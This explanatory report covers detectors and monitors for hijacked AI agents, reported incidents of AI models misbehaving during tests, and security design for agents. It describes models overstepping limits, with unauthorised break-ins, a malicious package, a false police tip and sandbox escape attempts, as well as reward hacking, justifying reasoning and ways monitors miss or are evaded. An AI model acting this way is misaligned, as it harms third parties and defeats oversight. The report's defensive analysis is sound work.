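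Since 2025, researchers have published many learned detectors that read an agent's tool calls to find out whether somebody has hijacked the agent. A common attack is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or other material that the agent reads. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless session. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

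Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, also found the random-split problem. His main dataset had 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones across 80 tasks, such as managing files or a calendar. A detector that used only tool names, response lengths and a coded version of the inputs scored 0.898 under a random split, but 0.640 when no task appeared in both training and test. Different tasks use different tools, so under a random split the detector could score well by learning which tools went with which tasks. The score of a detector that used the content of the calls fell much less, from 0.992 to 0.891.

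Zavrak's stricter split tests the detector on new tasks, but the test uses the same kinds of attack as the training data. Even among these kinds, detection varied widely. In one run, the detector caught 86.9% of attacks that changed both what the agent sent to a tool and what the tool returned, but only 36.8% of attacks that changed only what the agent sent. The second kind made up about 7% of the attacks in the dataset, so an overall detection rate would barely reflect it.

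*OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on kinds of attack missing from its training. The detector watches messages between agents that work together, updates itself as attacks and normal behaviour change, and uses an energy score to label some inputs "unknown". It faced four such categories of attack in the last 30 of 100 rounds. It detected 61.8% of these attacks on average, while wrongly flagging 4.8% of harmless agents. A fixed detector that had done well on known attacks caught 3.1%, and a version of that detector that kept learning caught 19.3%.

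Without the energy score, detection of the new categories fell to 0% and false alarms fell slightly. But attacks succeeded only somewhat more often, at 22.5%, up from 15.8%. The detection figure may therefore partly measure whether a system has an "unknown" label to give, and the gap between 61.8% and 3.1% probably overstates the difference in protection.

The system also learned from the correct answer after each round, whereas a real defender often never finds out about an attack that succeeded. Its training for the energy score used examples of inputs from outside the known classes, and its performance may depend on how closely real attacks resemble those examples. One of the four new categories consisted of familiar prompt injections with new wording, which are closer to evasion than to unanticipated inputs.

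### Rare attacks, unseen tools and a second benchmark

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, October 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of such detectors. In the evaluations that mixed harmful and harmless sessions, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test sessions. Real hijackings are probably much rarer. Six of the eleven evaluations did not test detectors on data from a second source.

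Abbasi and colleagues then tested several of their own detectors under harder conditions. One combined the agent's choice of tools with features such as the number of calls, and had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. If 20 of every 1,000 sessions were hijacked, this detector, with its threshold fixed on the training data, would catch about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 188 harmless sessions. Only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct, and this would fall to 3.9% if all the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

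Next they hid tool names at test time, to imitate an organisation whose agents use tools the detector has no data on. A neural network that read the sequence of tools had been the better of the two, with an AUROC of 0.936. With every name hidden, it fell to 0.674 and the combined detector fell to 0.787. A simpler detector that ignored tool names stayed at 0.830, above both. At the threshold fixed in training, the neural network's false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%.

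Part of the cause was that no training session contained an unknown tool, so the network never learned a useful meaning for its special "unknown tool" input. Abbasi and colleagues retrained the network with a random fifth of the tool names replaced by "unknown". Its AUROC with every name hidden then rose to 0.794, and its false positive rate stayed at 7% or below. This repair is simple, but it works only because the designers knew in advance that new tools would arrive.

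The harshest test used two public collections of agent sessions: AgentDrift, which a language model generated, and AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs. Every detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.473 and 0.520 on AgentDojo, about the same as guessing. One of these detectors, which classified each session by its words, had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, and it scored 0.996 on AgentDojo when they trained it there.

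Those near-perfect scores came largely from accidental patterns in how the collections were built. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions and in no harmless ones. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" was common in harmless sessions and rare in attacked ones. Other detectors relied on the length of tool outputs, which an attacker can influence. When Abbasi and colleagues made the injected text longer, the combined detector's detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They didn't check whether the longer attacks would still work.

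The two collections differ in many ways, including their tools, tasks and definitions of a successful attack, so the study can't isolate the cause of the failure. It does show that a detector can score almost perfectly on one collection without learning much about hijacking in general.

### Whether broad knowledge solves the problem

A general-purpose language model's training data describes far more attacks than any of these training sets contain. The model can also compare an agent's actions with the user's request, even when the attack doesn't resemble an earlier one. If these advantages are enough, language-model monitors may avoid much of the problem.

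Abbasi and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that they do. They tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions and asks whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. It had no training on either collection. On AgentDojo, where the trained detectors did no better than chance, it scored 0.930 with an open model, Llama 3.3, and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It also did well on each of AgentDrift's five domains, such as banking and medicine, without needing examples from any of them.

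This result deserves a little less weight because Meta had evaluated the monitor's instructions on AgentDojo and may have refined them with it in mind. Prompt injection was also well known long before these models existed, so it was probably in their training data. The test shows that the monitor can handle unfamiliar tools and tasks, which is a real advance over the trained detectors, but it doesn't show whether the monitor can handle a new kind of attack.

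The monitor also raised too many false alarms. Under its own rule for raising alerts, the version with the open model flagged 90.0% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, fewer than one alert in ten would be correct. At that rate, about one in three alerts from the version with Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be correct on AgentDojo, but only about one in 19 on AgentDrift. Anyone deploying either version would need to check its threshold on local data, as with a trained detector.

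The monitor relied partly on the names of tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names, the open model's AUROC on AgentDrift fell from 0.856 to 0.765. A name like "send_email" reveals a lot about what an action does, so a monitor that relies on such names may do worse when they are vague or misleading.

Broad knowledge also helps a monitor only with the question it is instructed to answer. AlignmentCheck looks for actions that serve a goal the user did not set, so even if it made no mistakes, it would pass a harmful action that a malicious user openly requested. It would also pass an agent that pursued the user's real goal by cheating, and a later section describes a language-model judge that passed an exploit missing from its instructions. A broader question might cover these cases, but it would also give the model more reasons to flag harmless sessions, and the narrow question already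 produces more false alarms than most security teams could investigate.

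## What monitors of AI agents failed to anticipate in 2026

A monitor can receive an input that its designers never considered even when nobody is attacking it. Any process that tries many options and keeps the ones that score well will also keep high-scoring options that its designers didn't intend. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell gave a well-known example in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. A computer connected transistors on a real circuit board in many different ways, measured the output of each arrangement, and made new arrangements by varying the best ones. Some of the high scorers were radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial.

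Bird and Layzell assumed that a repeating output would come from an oscillator. There was no intent to cheat. A simulation would probably not have produced the radio, because simulations of circuits don't usually include nearby computers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used the term "nearest unblocked strategy" for what tends to happen when designers respond to such a surprise by forbidding it. The AI's search moves to the best remaining option, which is often very similar to the forbidden one. Suppose an AI has the goal of making people happy and plans to give them heroin. If its programmers forbid heroin, some other drug may become the best plan, because the AI's goal hasn't changed.

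Much of language model training is a search of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when an automatic check finds that it succeeded. A model that earns the reward without doing the task is "reward hacking", as agents did when they found a coding benchmark's answers in the project's version history. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a month in the spring when the company, which makes the Claude models, froze changes to its training tasks to repair them. The company flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems including reward hacks and broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer.

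Anthropic also trained a model on 80 tasks it knew were hackable, to find out whether the model would then hack in other settings. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and Anthropic simulated a simplified version of that attack. In September, it reported that the model trained on hackable tasks attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models ever did. The exploits were deliberately easy, so the result reflects the model's willingness to attack more than its skill.

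### A homicide tip that the rules allowed

In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

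On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page that had a tip form for an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, more than ten weeks later, and told the police in early October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

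The instructions worked as a denylist, which forbids what it names and permits everything else. A monitor that perfectly enforced the rules on logins, accounts, personal data and purchases would still have let the tip through. The rule against destructive submissions is less clear. A false witness statement in a murder case could do real damage, but whoever wrote the rule may well have been thinking of deleted data, so a monitor would have had to decide whether the tip counted as "destructive".

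Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended behaviour: models submitted sensitive forms, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. For example, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee while helping a researcher with a statistics project.

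Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that when a model can't finish its task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. This is close to Yudkowsky's description, since the restriction blocks the usual route and the model takes another. The police tip fits less well because the model faced no obstacle. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content for its task. A rule about submitting forms probably would have prevented the tip, but better rules about obstacles would not have.

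Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effect. It built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations while it checked that its monitoring was reliable. The tests of the new tools, like AISI's estimate of the cheating it had missed, covered only known cases.

### Four break-ins during security tests

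The more serious cases happened during tests of hacking ability. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find hidden information, called the flag. On 9 September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which models doing such exercises broke into the systems of real organisations.

An outside company, Irregular, had built all four exercises. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration mistake. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public versions, because these would interfere with measuring what a model can do.

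| Model | What went wrong with the exercise | What the model did | How its written reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Took user data from the company and, in one run, deleted a user's account | A real company taking part in the exercise |
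| Claude Mythos 5 | A plausible route to the flag led through a public software registry | Published a malicious package there, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | A simulation |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into another organisation's systems | A simulation, until the model recognised a real company and stopped |

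The registry in the Mythos 5 case was PyPI, from which most people install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked its credentials in the process. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour. As with the police tip, a monitor outside Anthropic responded first, but this time some harm had already occurred.

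### "You have no internet access"

None of the four sets of instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The sentence about internet access only described the environment, so when it turned out to be false, it left the model with no rule to follow. It may also have encouraged the model to treat real systems as imitations. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to list the permitted targets and actions.

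Anthropic's later experiments suggest that this would have helped. Researchers edited the Opus 4.7 transcript at a point shortly before the attack on the real company, then let the model continue from there many times. Without any edits, the model took some action against the company's site in about 69% of reruns. Adding a registration record showing a real, long-established business made almost no difference (67%), probably because the model already described the company as real. A notice on the site saying access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading pages or data. A note from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero.

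Mythos 5 was more likely to stop if it had just read a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. When researchers inserted the reminder as the last thing the model read, it stopped in 90% of reruns, compared with 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder and none when there was no reminder. The original runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a rule stated once at the start might have had much less effect by the end.

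The models also lacked a good way to give up. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abort its exercise after breaking its target, failed because of a fault in the software running the test, and tried seven more times. When researchers reran the internal research model's transcript, they added an option to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns of finding that its target was down. The exercise designers expected the model to find the flag or run out of time, and seem not to have planned for an exercise that broke halfway.

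### Which transcripts anybody read

Anthropic had been monitoring its own agents before the summer, but much of that effort went to the coding agents its staff used. In August, Anthropic admitted that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. It had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

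Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that an exercise containing only fictional companies can appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real. This is true as long as the exercise is sealed off. The decision about where to monitor therefore relied on the same assumption of isolation as the exercise, and one configuration mistake defeated both. The layers of US aviation security failed together in September 2001 for a similar reason.

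Anthropic began searching for incidents on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents the next day. The affected organisations that it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. According to a letter published by the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months and nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught it.

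The first review had also missed some transcripts. To save time, Anthropic had relied on a search by an AI agent, which left out a set of runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The runs contained the fourth incident, which involved the early Opus 4.6 and dated from January. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months, even though the first review was meant to find such incidents.

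Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, as well as training runs and the logs of agents working for other agents. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

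This is much stronger evidence than the first review provided, but it has limits. The second stage read only about 2% of the transcripts, so the result depends on how well the first stage chose them. Finding the four incidents again shows only that the search worked on cases its designers already knew about. The September result also covers only incidents as severe as those four, so it doesn't rule out lesser ones. Nearly three weeks after publishing it, Anthropic discovered the police tip, which it considers much less severe.

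Other laboratories have similar gaps. OpenAI has said that its monitoring leaves out a small part of its internal coding agents' traffic. IT Brief UK reports that the company cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the monitoring misses in open-ended use.

### A combination that no test included

Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models' behaviour did not reveal the potential for misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic identified a specific gap in its testing, which had never included a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

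Exercises often include realistic details, and machines often break, but testers who vary one condition at a time can miss what happens when two occur together. Testers can't try every combination, because ten conditions with two settings each give 1,024 combinations, and an agent's work can vary in far more than ten ways.

Anthropic could easily produce the behaviour once it knew what to look for. It built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and had an automated tester run them. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

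These percentages probably overstate how often a model would behave this way in an ordinary broken exercise, since the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning also treated some part of the situation as fake, which was correct because the runs were simulated. Even so, the behaviour appeared in most runs under the right conditions. The earlier audits missed it because they never created those conditions, not because the behaviour was rare.

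A second set of simulations used ordinary programming tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and less capable model, tried in 70%, so the tendency was not new and also occurred outside hacking exercises.

The gap in testing may also have affected Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on extra tasks meant to teach it to respect boundaries, including impossible tasks where it was rewarded for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other, which was trained without these tasks. It scored slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found it much more pleasant to use.

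It now considers that decision a mistake. It later trained a copy of Mythos 5 from a midway point with more of these boundary tasks, and measured how far each model twisted evidence to justify its actions, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The copy averaged about 2.8, and the released model about 4.1.

### Taking the agent's word for it

A language model's written reasoning is often the most convenient evidence of why it did something. In July, Anthropic relied heavily on the reasoning in the Mythos 5 transcript, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. In September, Anthropic withdrew this interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model had written.

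Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original model's reasoning had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of cases, described the results as part of a simulation in 72%, and not addressed whether the system was real in the rest. The model could evidently interpret this evidence correctly but usually didn't during the task.

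Researchers also edited the transcript just before the model committed to publishing the package. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with publishing stayed at about 45%. The model stopped publishing by the original route only when told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of those reruns.

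If the belief in a simulation had been driving the model's actions, weakening it should have changed them. The experiment suggests that the stated belief was partly a justification for continuing, but does not show that the model was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and its attempts to compare the written reasoning with the model's internal activity were inconclusive. The edited transcripts also began after the model had already taken many steps towards the attack.

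Some offline monitors, which review transcripts after the event, would have flagged two of the three incidents that Anthropic examined in depth but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's account of its situation. People had made much the same mistake in July, and Price Waterhouse had made it with the letters from McKesson's suppliers, each time accepting an explanation that came from the party under examination.

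Monitors should still consider an agent's reasoning, which is useful evidence of what the agent is attempting but a weak basis for deciding whether the agent's surroundings are real or whether it has permission. Opus 4.7's reasoning revealed that it knew it was dealing with a real company, which its actions alone might not have shown. Anthropic's researchers still trust written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than their other methods, mainly because they have more experience interpreting them.

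### What live monitors would have caught

A live monitor judges an action before the agent carries it out, and can block it. Anthropic tested several live monitors on the incident transcripts and got better results. After July, it built a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that it reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents.

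Two other safeguards provide a fairer test, because Anthropic had not built them for this kind of failure. One is the classifiers that stop customers from using Claude Fable 5 for hacking. They would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic tested them on, but within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), mostly because the instructions described an attack. They would also have stopped a properly sealed exercise, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking tests. When researchers had them judge only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many from before the models reached the internet.

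The other safeguard is the monitor in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It judges each action the agent proposes, and would have stopped two of the three incidents. It would have blocked 55% of Opus 4.7's actions and 66% of Mythos 5's. In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone after a block. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again, much as Yudkowsky's account would predict, but its changes were simple, and Anthropic expects that the monitor would have kept blocking it.

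These results suggest that the incidents were preventable with tools that mostly existed already. The tools were not running, because the exercises seemed safe and a monitor that flags hacking is hard to use in a test of hacking. A monitor given the list of in-scope systems could avoid this problem by flagging only attacks on other systems. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run a monitor with that information.

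### Accident, recklessness and attack

Calling the four incidents "attacks" can mislead. The models deliberately broke into computers because the exercise asked them to. Anthropic found no evidence that any of them tried to evade oversight, pursue a goal beyond the exercise or coordinate with other agents, and none tried to hide what it had done.

Several elements were accidents. Nobody meant to connect the exercises to the internet or to give the fictional company a real company's name. The police tip also seems closest to an accident, if Anthropic is right that the model was only filling in an example. The early Opus 4.6 is a mixed case because it tried to stop eight times but then attacked machines without asking whether it was allowed to.

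Mythos 5 is the clearest example of recklessness, meaning that it pursued a narrow task despite signs that it might harm others. It wrote early in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then looked for ways to pay for a phone number, registered an account with a disposable email address and published the package anyway. The internal research model looks better because it stopped when it recognised a real company, but that may have been partly luck. When researchers reran that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases.

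This kind of behaviour can occur without a configuration mistake. In separate tests by AISI, the UK institute, Mythos 5 was intentionally given internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic reported seeing no attempt to evade oversight in the four earlier incidents, but that finding does not cover these runs.

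The finding also comes from Anthropic, which made the models, and the company's first account had already needed correction. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

How much a monitor's success proves depends on whether the failure it caught was accidental, reckless or deliberate. An agent that submits a form because nobody told it not to will not adapt to the monitor. A reckless agent may try another route when it meets a block, but only because the block is in its way. An agent or person who set out to defeat the monitor would study it first and choose an approach accordingly. Anthropic's replays tested its monitors on transcripts of accidents and recklessness, and detection rates could be much lower against someone trying to evade the monitors.

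## Limiting what can arrive and checking results independently

An attacker trying to defeat a monitor will look for an input that its designers forgot. Designers can make such inputs less useful by limiting what the system accepts and checking its results against outside evidence. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) explained why it isn't enough to list attacks and block them. The goal is to prevent all unauthorised use, and proving that a design does so means showing that somebody has anticipated every possible threat. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws either, so the paper offered eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious.

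Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay about 400 invoices a month and to book deliveries by filling in web forms. Its first monitor is a denylist that blocks payments to bank accounts used in past frauds, payments over $10,000, and typing passwords into websites. Someone then emails a $4,000 invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist, payable to a newly opened bank account. The invoice doesn't match anything on the list, so the agent pays it.

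### Refusing whatever nobody has approved

One of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse every request unless a rule permits it. An allowlist applies this principle by listing what is permitted. The company could let the agent pay only suppliers that its purchasing staff have approved, and submit forms only on the websites of four named delivery firms. The payment to the fictitious supplier would then fail, even if nobody at the company had imagined that fraud. A similar list would have stopped the false homicide tip, unless it included a police website.

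Allowlists also fail more safely than denylists when their designers overlook something. If the company forgets to approve a real supplier, the supplier complains about not being paid and somebody corrects the list. But if it leaves a kind of fraud off a denylist, the fraudulent payments go through without anyone complaining. Saltzer and Schroeder expected such oversights because some parts of a large system will always get too little thought.

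An allowlist can work without analyzing the attack. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) points out that a network rule can block the public internet without analyzing how an agent plans to complete its task. Simple software can therefore restrict a far more capable agent, as long as the agent can't get around the rule.

Yudkowsky drew a related distinction in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A programmer with "ordinary paranoia" imagines attacks and blocks them, while one with "security mindset" also looks for assumptions the system could do without. To protect a file of passwords, the first programmer might encrypt the file and hide the key. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may find a way to make it do so. Hiding seven keys in different places adds little, because someone who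 can read the disk directly may get them all at once.

The second programmer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can compare with what a user types but can't easily turn back into the password. The system no longer depends on keeping the file secret, although hashing doesn't protect a user whose password is easy to guess, such as "password".

The company has a similar choice about forged bank details. It could try to make the agent better at spotting them, or it could design the system so that the agent never handles bank details. In the second design, the agent gives a supplier's reference number and a separate payment program looks up the account. A forged account number on an invoice then has no effect, however convincing the invoice is. The company still has to protect the file of accounts, including from changes by the agent.

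### Making the check and the payment use the same data

An allowlist can fail if the program that checks an input interprets it differently from the program that acts on it. Language-theoretic security (LangSec) tries to prevent this. One of its slogans is "Full Recognition Before Processing!", which means that designers define exactly what a valid input looks like, and dedicated code checks the whole input against that definition before any other code uses it.

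Many programs instead scatter their checks through the code, so by the time one fails, the program has already acted on part of a bad input. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues examined 47 security flaws reported between January 2015 and June 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They estimated that better design of this kind would have prevented 35 of them. The estimate may be generous because they made it after the flaws were known, but it suggests that many flaws in security software have little to do with cryptography.

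The Android "Master Key" flaws arose because the program that verified the digital signature on an app's package interpreted the package differently from the program that installed it. An attacker could therefore get a phone to install unverified contents. Stronger signatures would not have prevented this. Part of the repair was to have verification and installation use the same parser, the code that interprets the file.

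An invoice PDF can contain one total in its machine-readable text and display another on the page, so a monitor that reads the text may approve a different amount from the one an agent sees. To avoid this, a company could have the agent turn each invoice into a record with four fields: supplier number, order number, amount and currency. The monitor checks this record, and the payment program uses only that record. Programmers call this a narrow typed interface, because it has few fields and each accepts only one type of value. It leaves no room for a second account number or an instruction in English.

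In October 2026, Anthropic reported unintended actions by Claude, including its use of URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages. A shortened address redirects the browser to another one, so the monitor would have to check every address in the chain, including the one that finally receives the form.

LangSec can't make English safe to read, because English has no exact definition of a valid input. Momot and colleagues recommend simple formats partly because software can determine whether two parsers for such a format accept the same inputs, which is impossible in general for more complex formats. But much of the agent's value comes from reading ordinary emails. A malicious email may still confuse the agent, but the fixed record only lets it ask the company to pay an approved supplier for an existing order.

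### What narrower permissions cost

Permissions can be narrow in several ways. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes five levels, which the table applies to the invoice agent.

| Level | What the developer limits | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the agent can see | It has a payment tool and a form tool, but no general browser |
| Calls | Whether the current step needs the tool | It can't make payments while booking a delivery |
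| Arguments | The recipient, amount or content | It can pay only an approved supplier, up to the value of the order |
| Data | How much information a tool returns | It learns whether a payment succeeded, but not the bank balance |
| Delegation | What a helper agent may do | A helper that reads invoices can't pay them |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how many attacks such limits prevent, how often they block legitimate work, and how much they burden users. It also warns that if software works out the permissions from a written request, an attacker who manipulates the request may get broader permissions than the user intended.

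*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off on AgentDojo, one of the collections Abbasi and colleagues used. Its system uses only the user's objective to list the tools a task should need, then checks the agent's calls against that list. This stopped about 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and each check took microseconds. But at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool missing from the list. Stricter versions cut the attack success rate to 4.3% and 2.0%, but probably blocked more harmless work.

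A simpler defence that comes with AgentDojo has a language model select the tools. It allowed 6.5% of attacks to succeed with no loss of usefulness, so the case for the more elaborate system depends on how much it matters to lower that rate by a few more percentage points.

The undefended success rate in that study, 45.7%, came from recordings of an older agent. A newer agent with no defence followed the malicious instructions in none of 20 runs. This is encouraging, but 20 runs are too few to show that the agent is safe. If attacks succeeded 10% of the time, 20 runs would include no successes about 12% of the time.

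Tighter restrictions can reduce the number of tasks agents complete. *APPA* (2026) tested information-flow control, which limits where data can go based on where it came from. None of its 720 attacks succeeded, and agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of their tasks. With permissive settings, agents completed 90.0% to 92.5%, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. Agents in the restricted system also relied on help finding another way to finish after a block. When the researchers removed one part of this help, an agent completed only 35.0% of its tasks on a second benchmark, and security did not improve because attack success was already zero.

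Restrictions help least when an attack needs only tools the agent is allowed to use. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four language models, with 500 attack cases per model in each of two agent designs. On average, attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when agents chose their steps as they went, and 79.05% when they planned first. More capable models tended to be easier to manipulate, which seems to conflict with the newer agent's perfect record in 20 runs. The difference may be that these attacks were carefully crafted to misuse the agents' tools.

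*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* assumes that harm happens when an agent changes something or contacts the outside world, but acknowledges that an attack could leak data through permitted reads alone. At the company, an approved packaging supplier could send 50 invoices for $900 each for boxes it never delivered, and the allowlist would permit all of them if each matched an existing order.

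### Cutting off the live internet

Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic had suspended live web access for its internal evaluations. This much broader restriction protects every form on every website, without anyone having to decide which ones are sensitive. But an evaluation without live access can't fully show how a model behaves on the live web, where many customers will use it.

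This protection also depends on a properly sealed test environment. OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic found configuration mistakes that its own models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. In August it had asked outside testers to block every connection except the one to the model itself, and to verify this before every evaluation. It also wanted them to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.

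Some researchers worry that companies have improved containment faster than detection. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. Even with an allowlist, it is still necessary to check whether an agent has got around it.

### Asking a person to approve exceptions

A system that refuses by default needs a way to handle legitimate exceptions. If the company's agent were like the one in the AgentDojo study, at least 60 of its 400 invoices a month would need a tool the system had not approved. The company could ask an employee to decide. In MIRI's dialogue, Yudkowsky recommends having AI systems wait for an operator to say yes, rather than relying on the operator to notice a problem and say no in time. This protects the company when the operator is busy or asleep, but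 not when the operator approves a request without understanding it.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that people who supervise agents need to understand the system's limits, see what it is doing and have real control over it. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh doubt that supervisors usually meet these conditions. More reliable agents can also be harder to supervise, because people become complacent. An employee who approves 60 reasonable requests every month might approve the next one out of habit, much as people searching for rare targets get used to answering "no".

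The company could reduce the number of requests by adding common, harmless exceptions to the allowlist. It should also give the employee the original order and a telephone number from the company's own records, so that they can call the supplier and check. Someone who sees only the agent's summary can judge little more than whether it sounds plausible. Passi and Singh also want employers to give supervisors enough time, training and authority to act on what they find; without these, the employee may be there mainly to take the blame.

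### Evidence that the agent cannot change

The company can also check what actually happened, using evidence that neither the agent nor the supplier controls. The depository's records would have exposed Madoff's missing shares, and asking the Bank of Portugal directly could have exposed Alves Reis's forged contract.

One way to check results independently is reconciliation, which compares totals from separate records that should agree. Suppose the bank's records show that the company paid $236,000 for goods in a month. The warehouse staff keep their own record of deliveries, which were worth $191,000 at the prices in the company's orders. The $45,000 difference is exactly the value of the 50 false packaging invoices. Nobody has to know how the fraud worked to find the gap, and a software fault that paid invoices twice could create one too.

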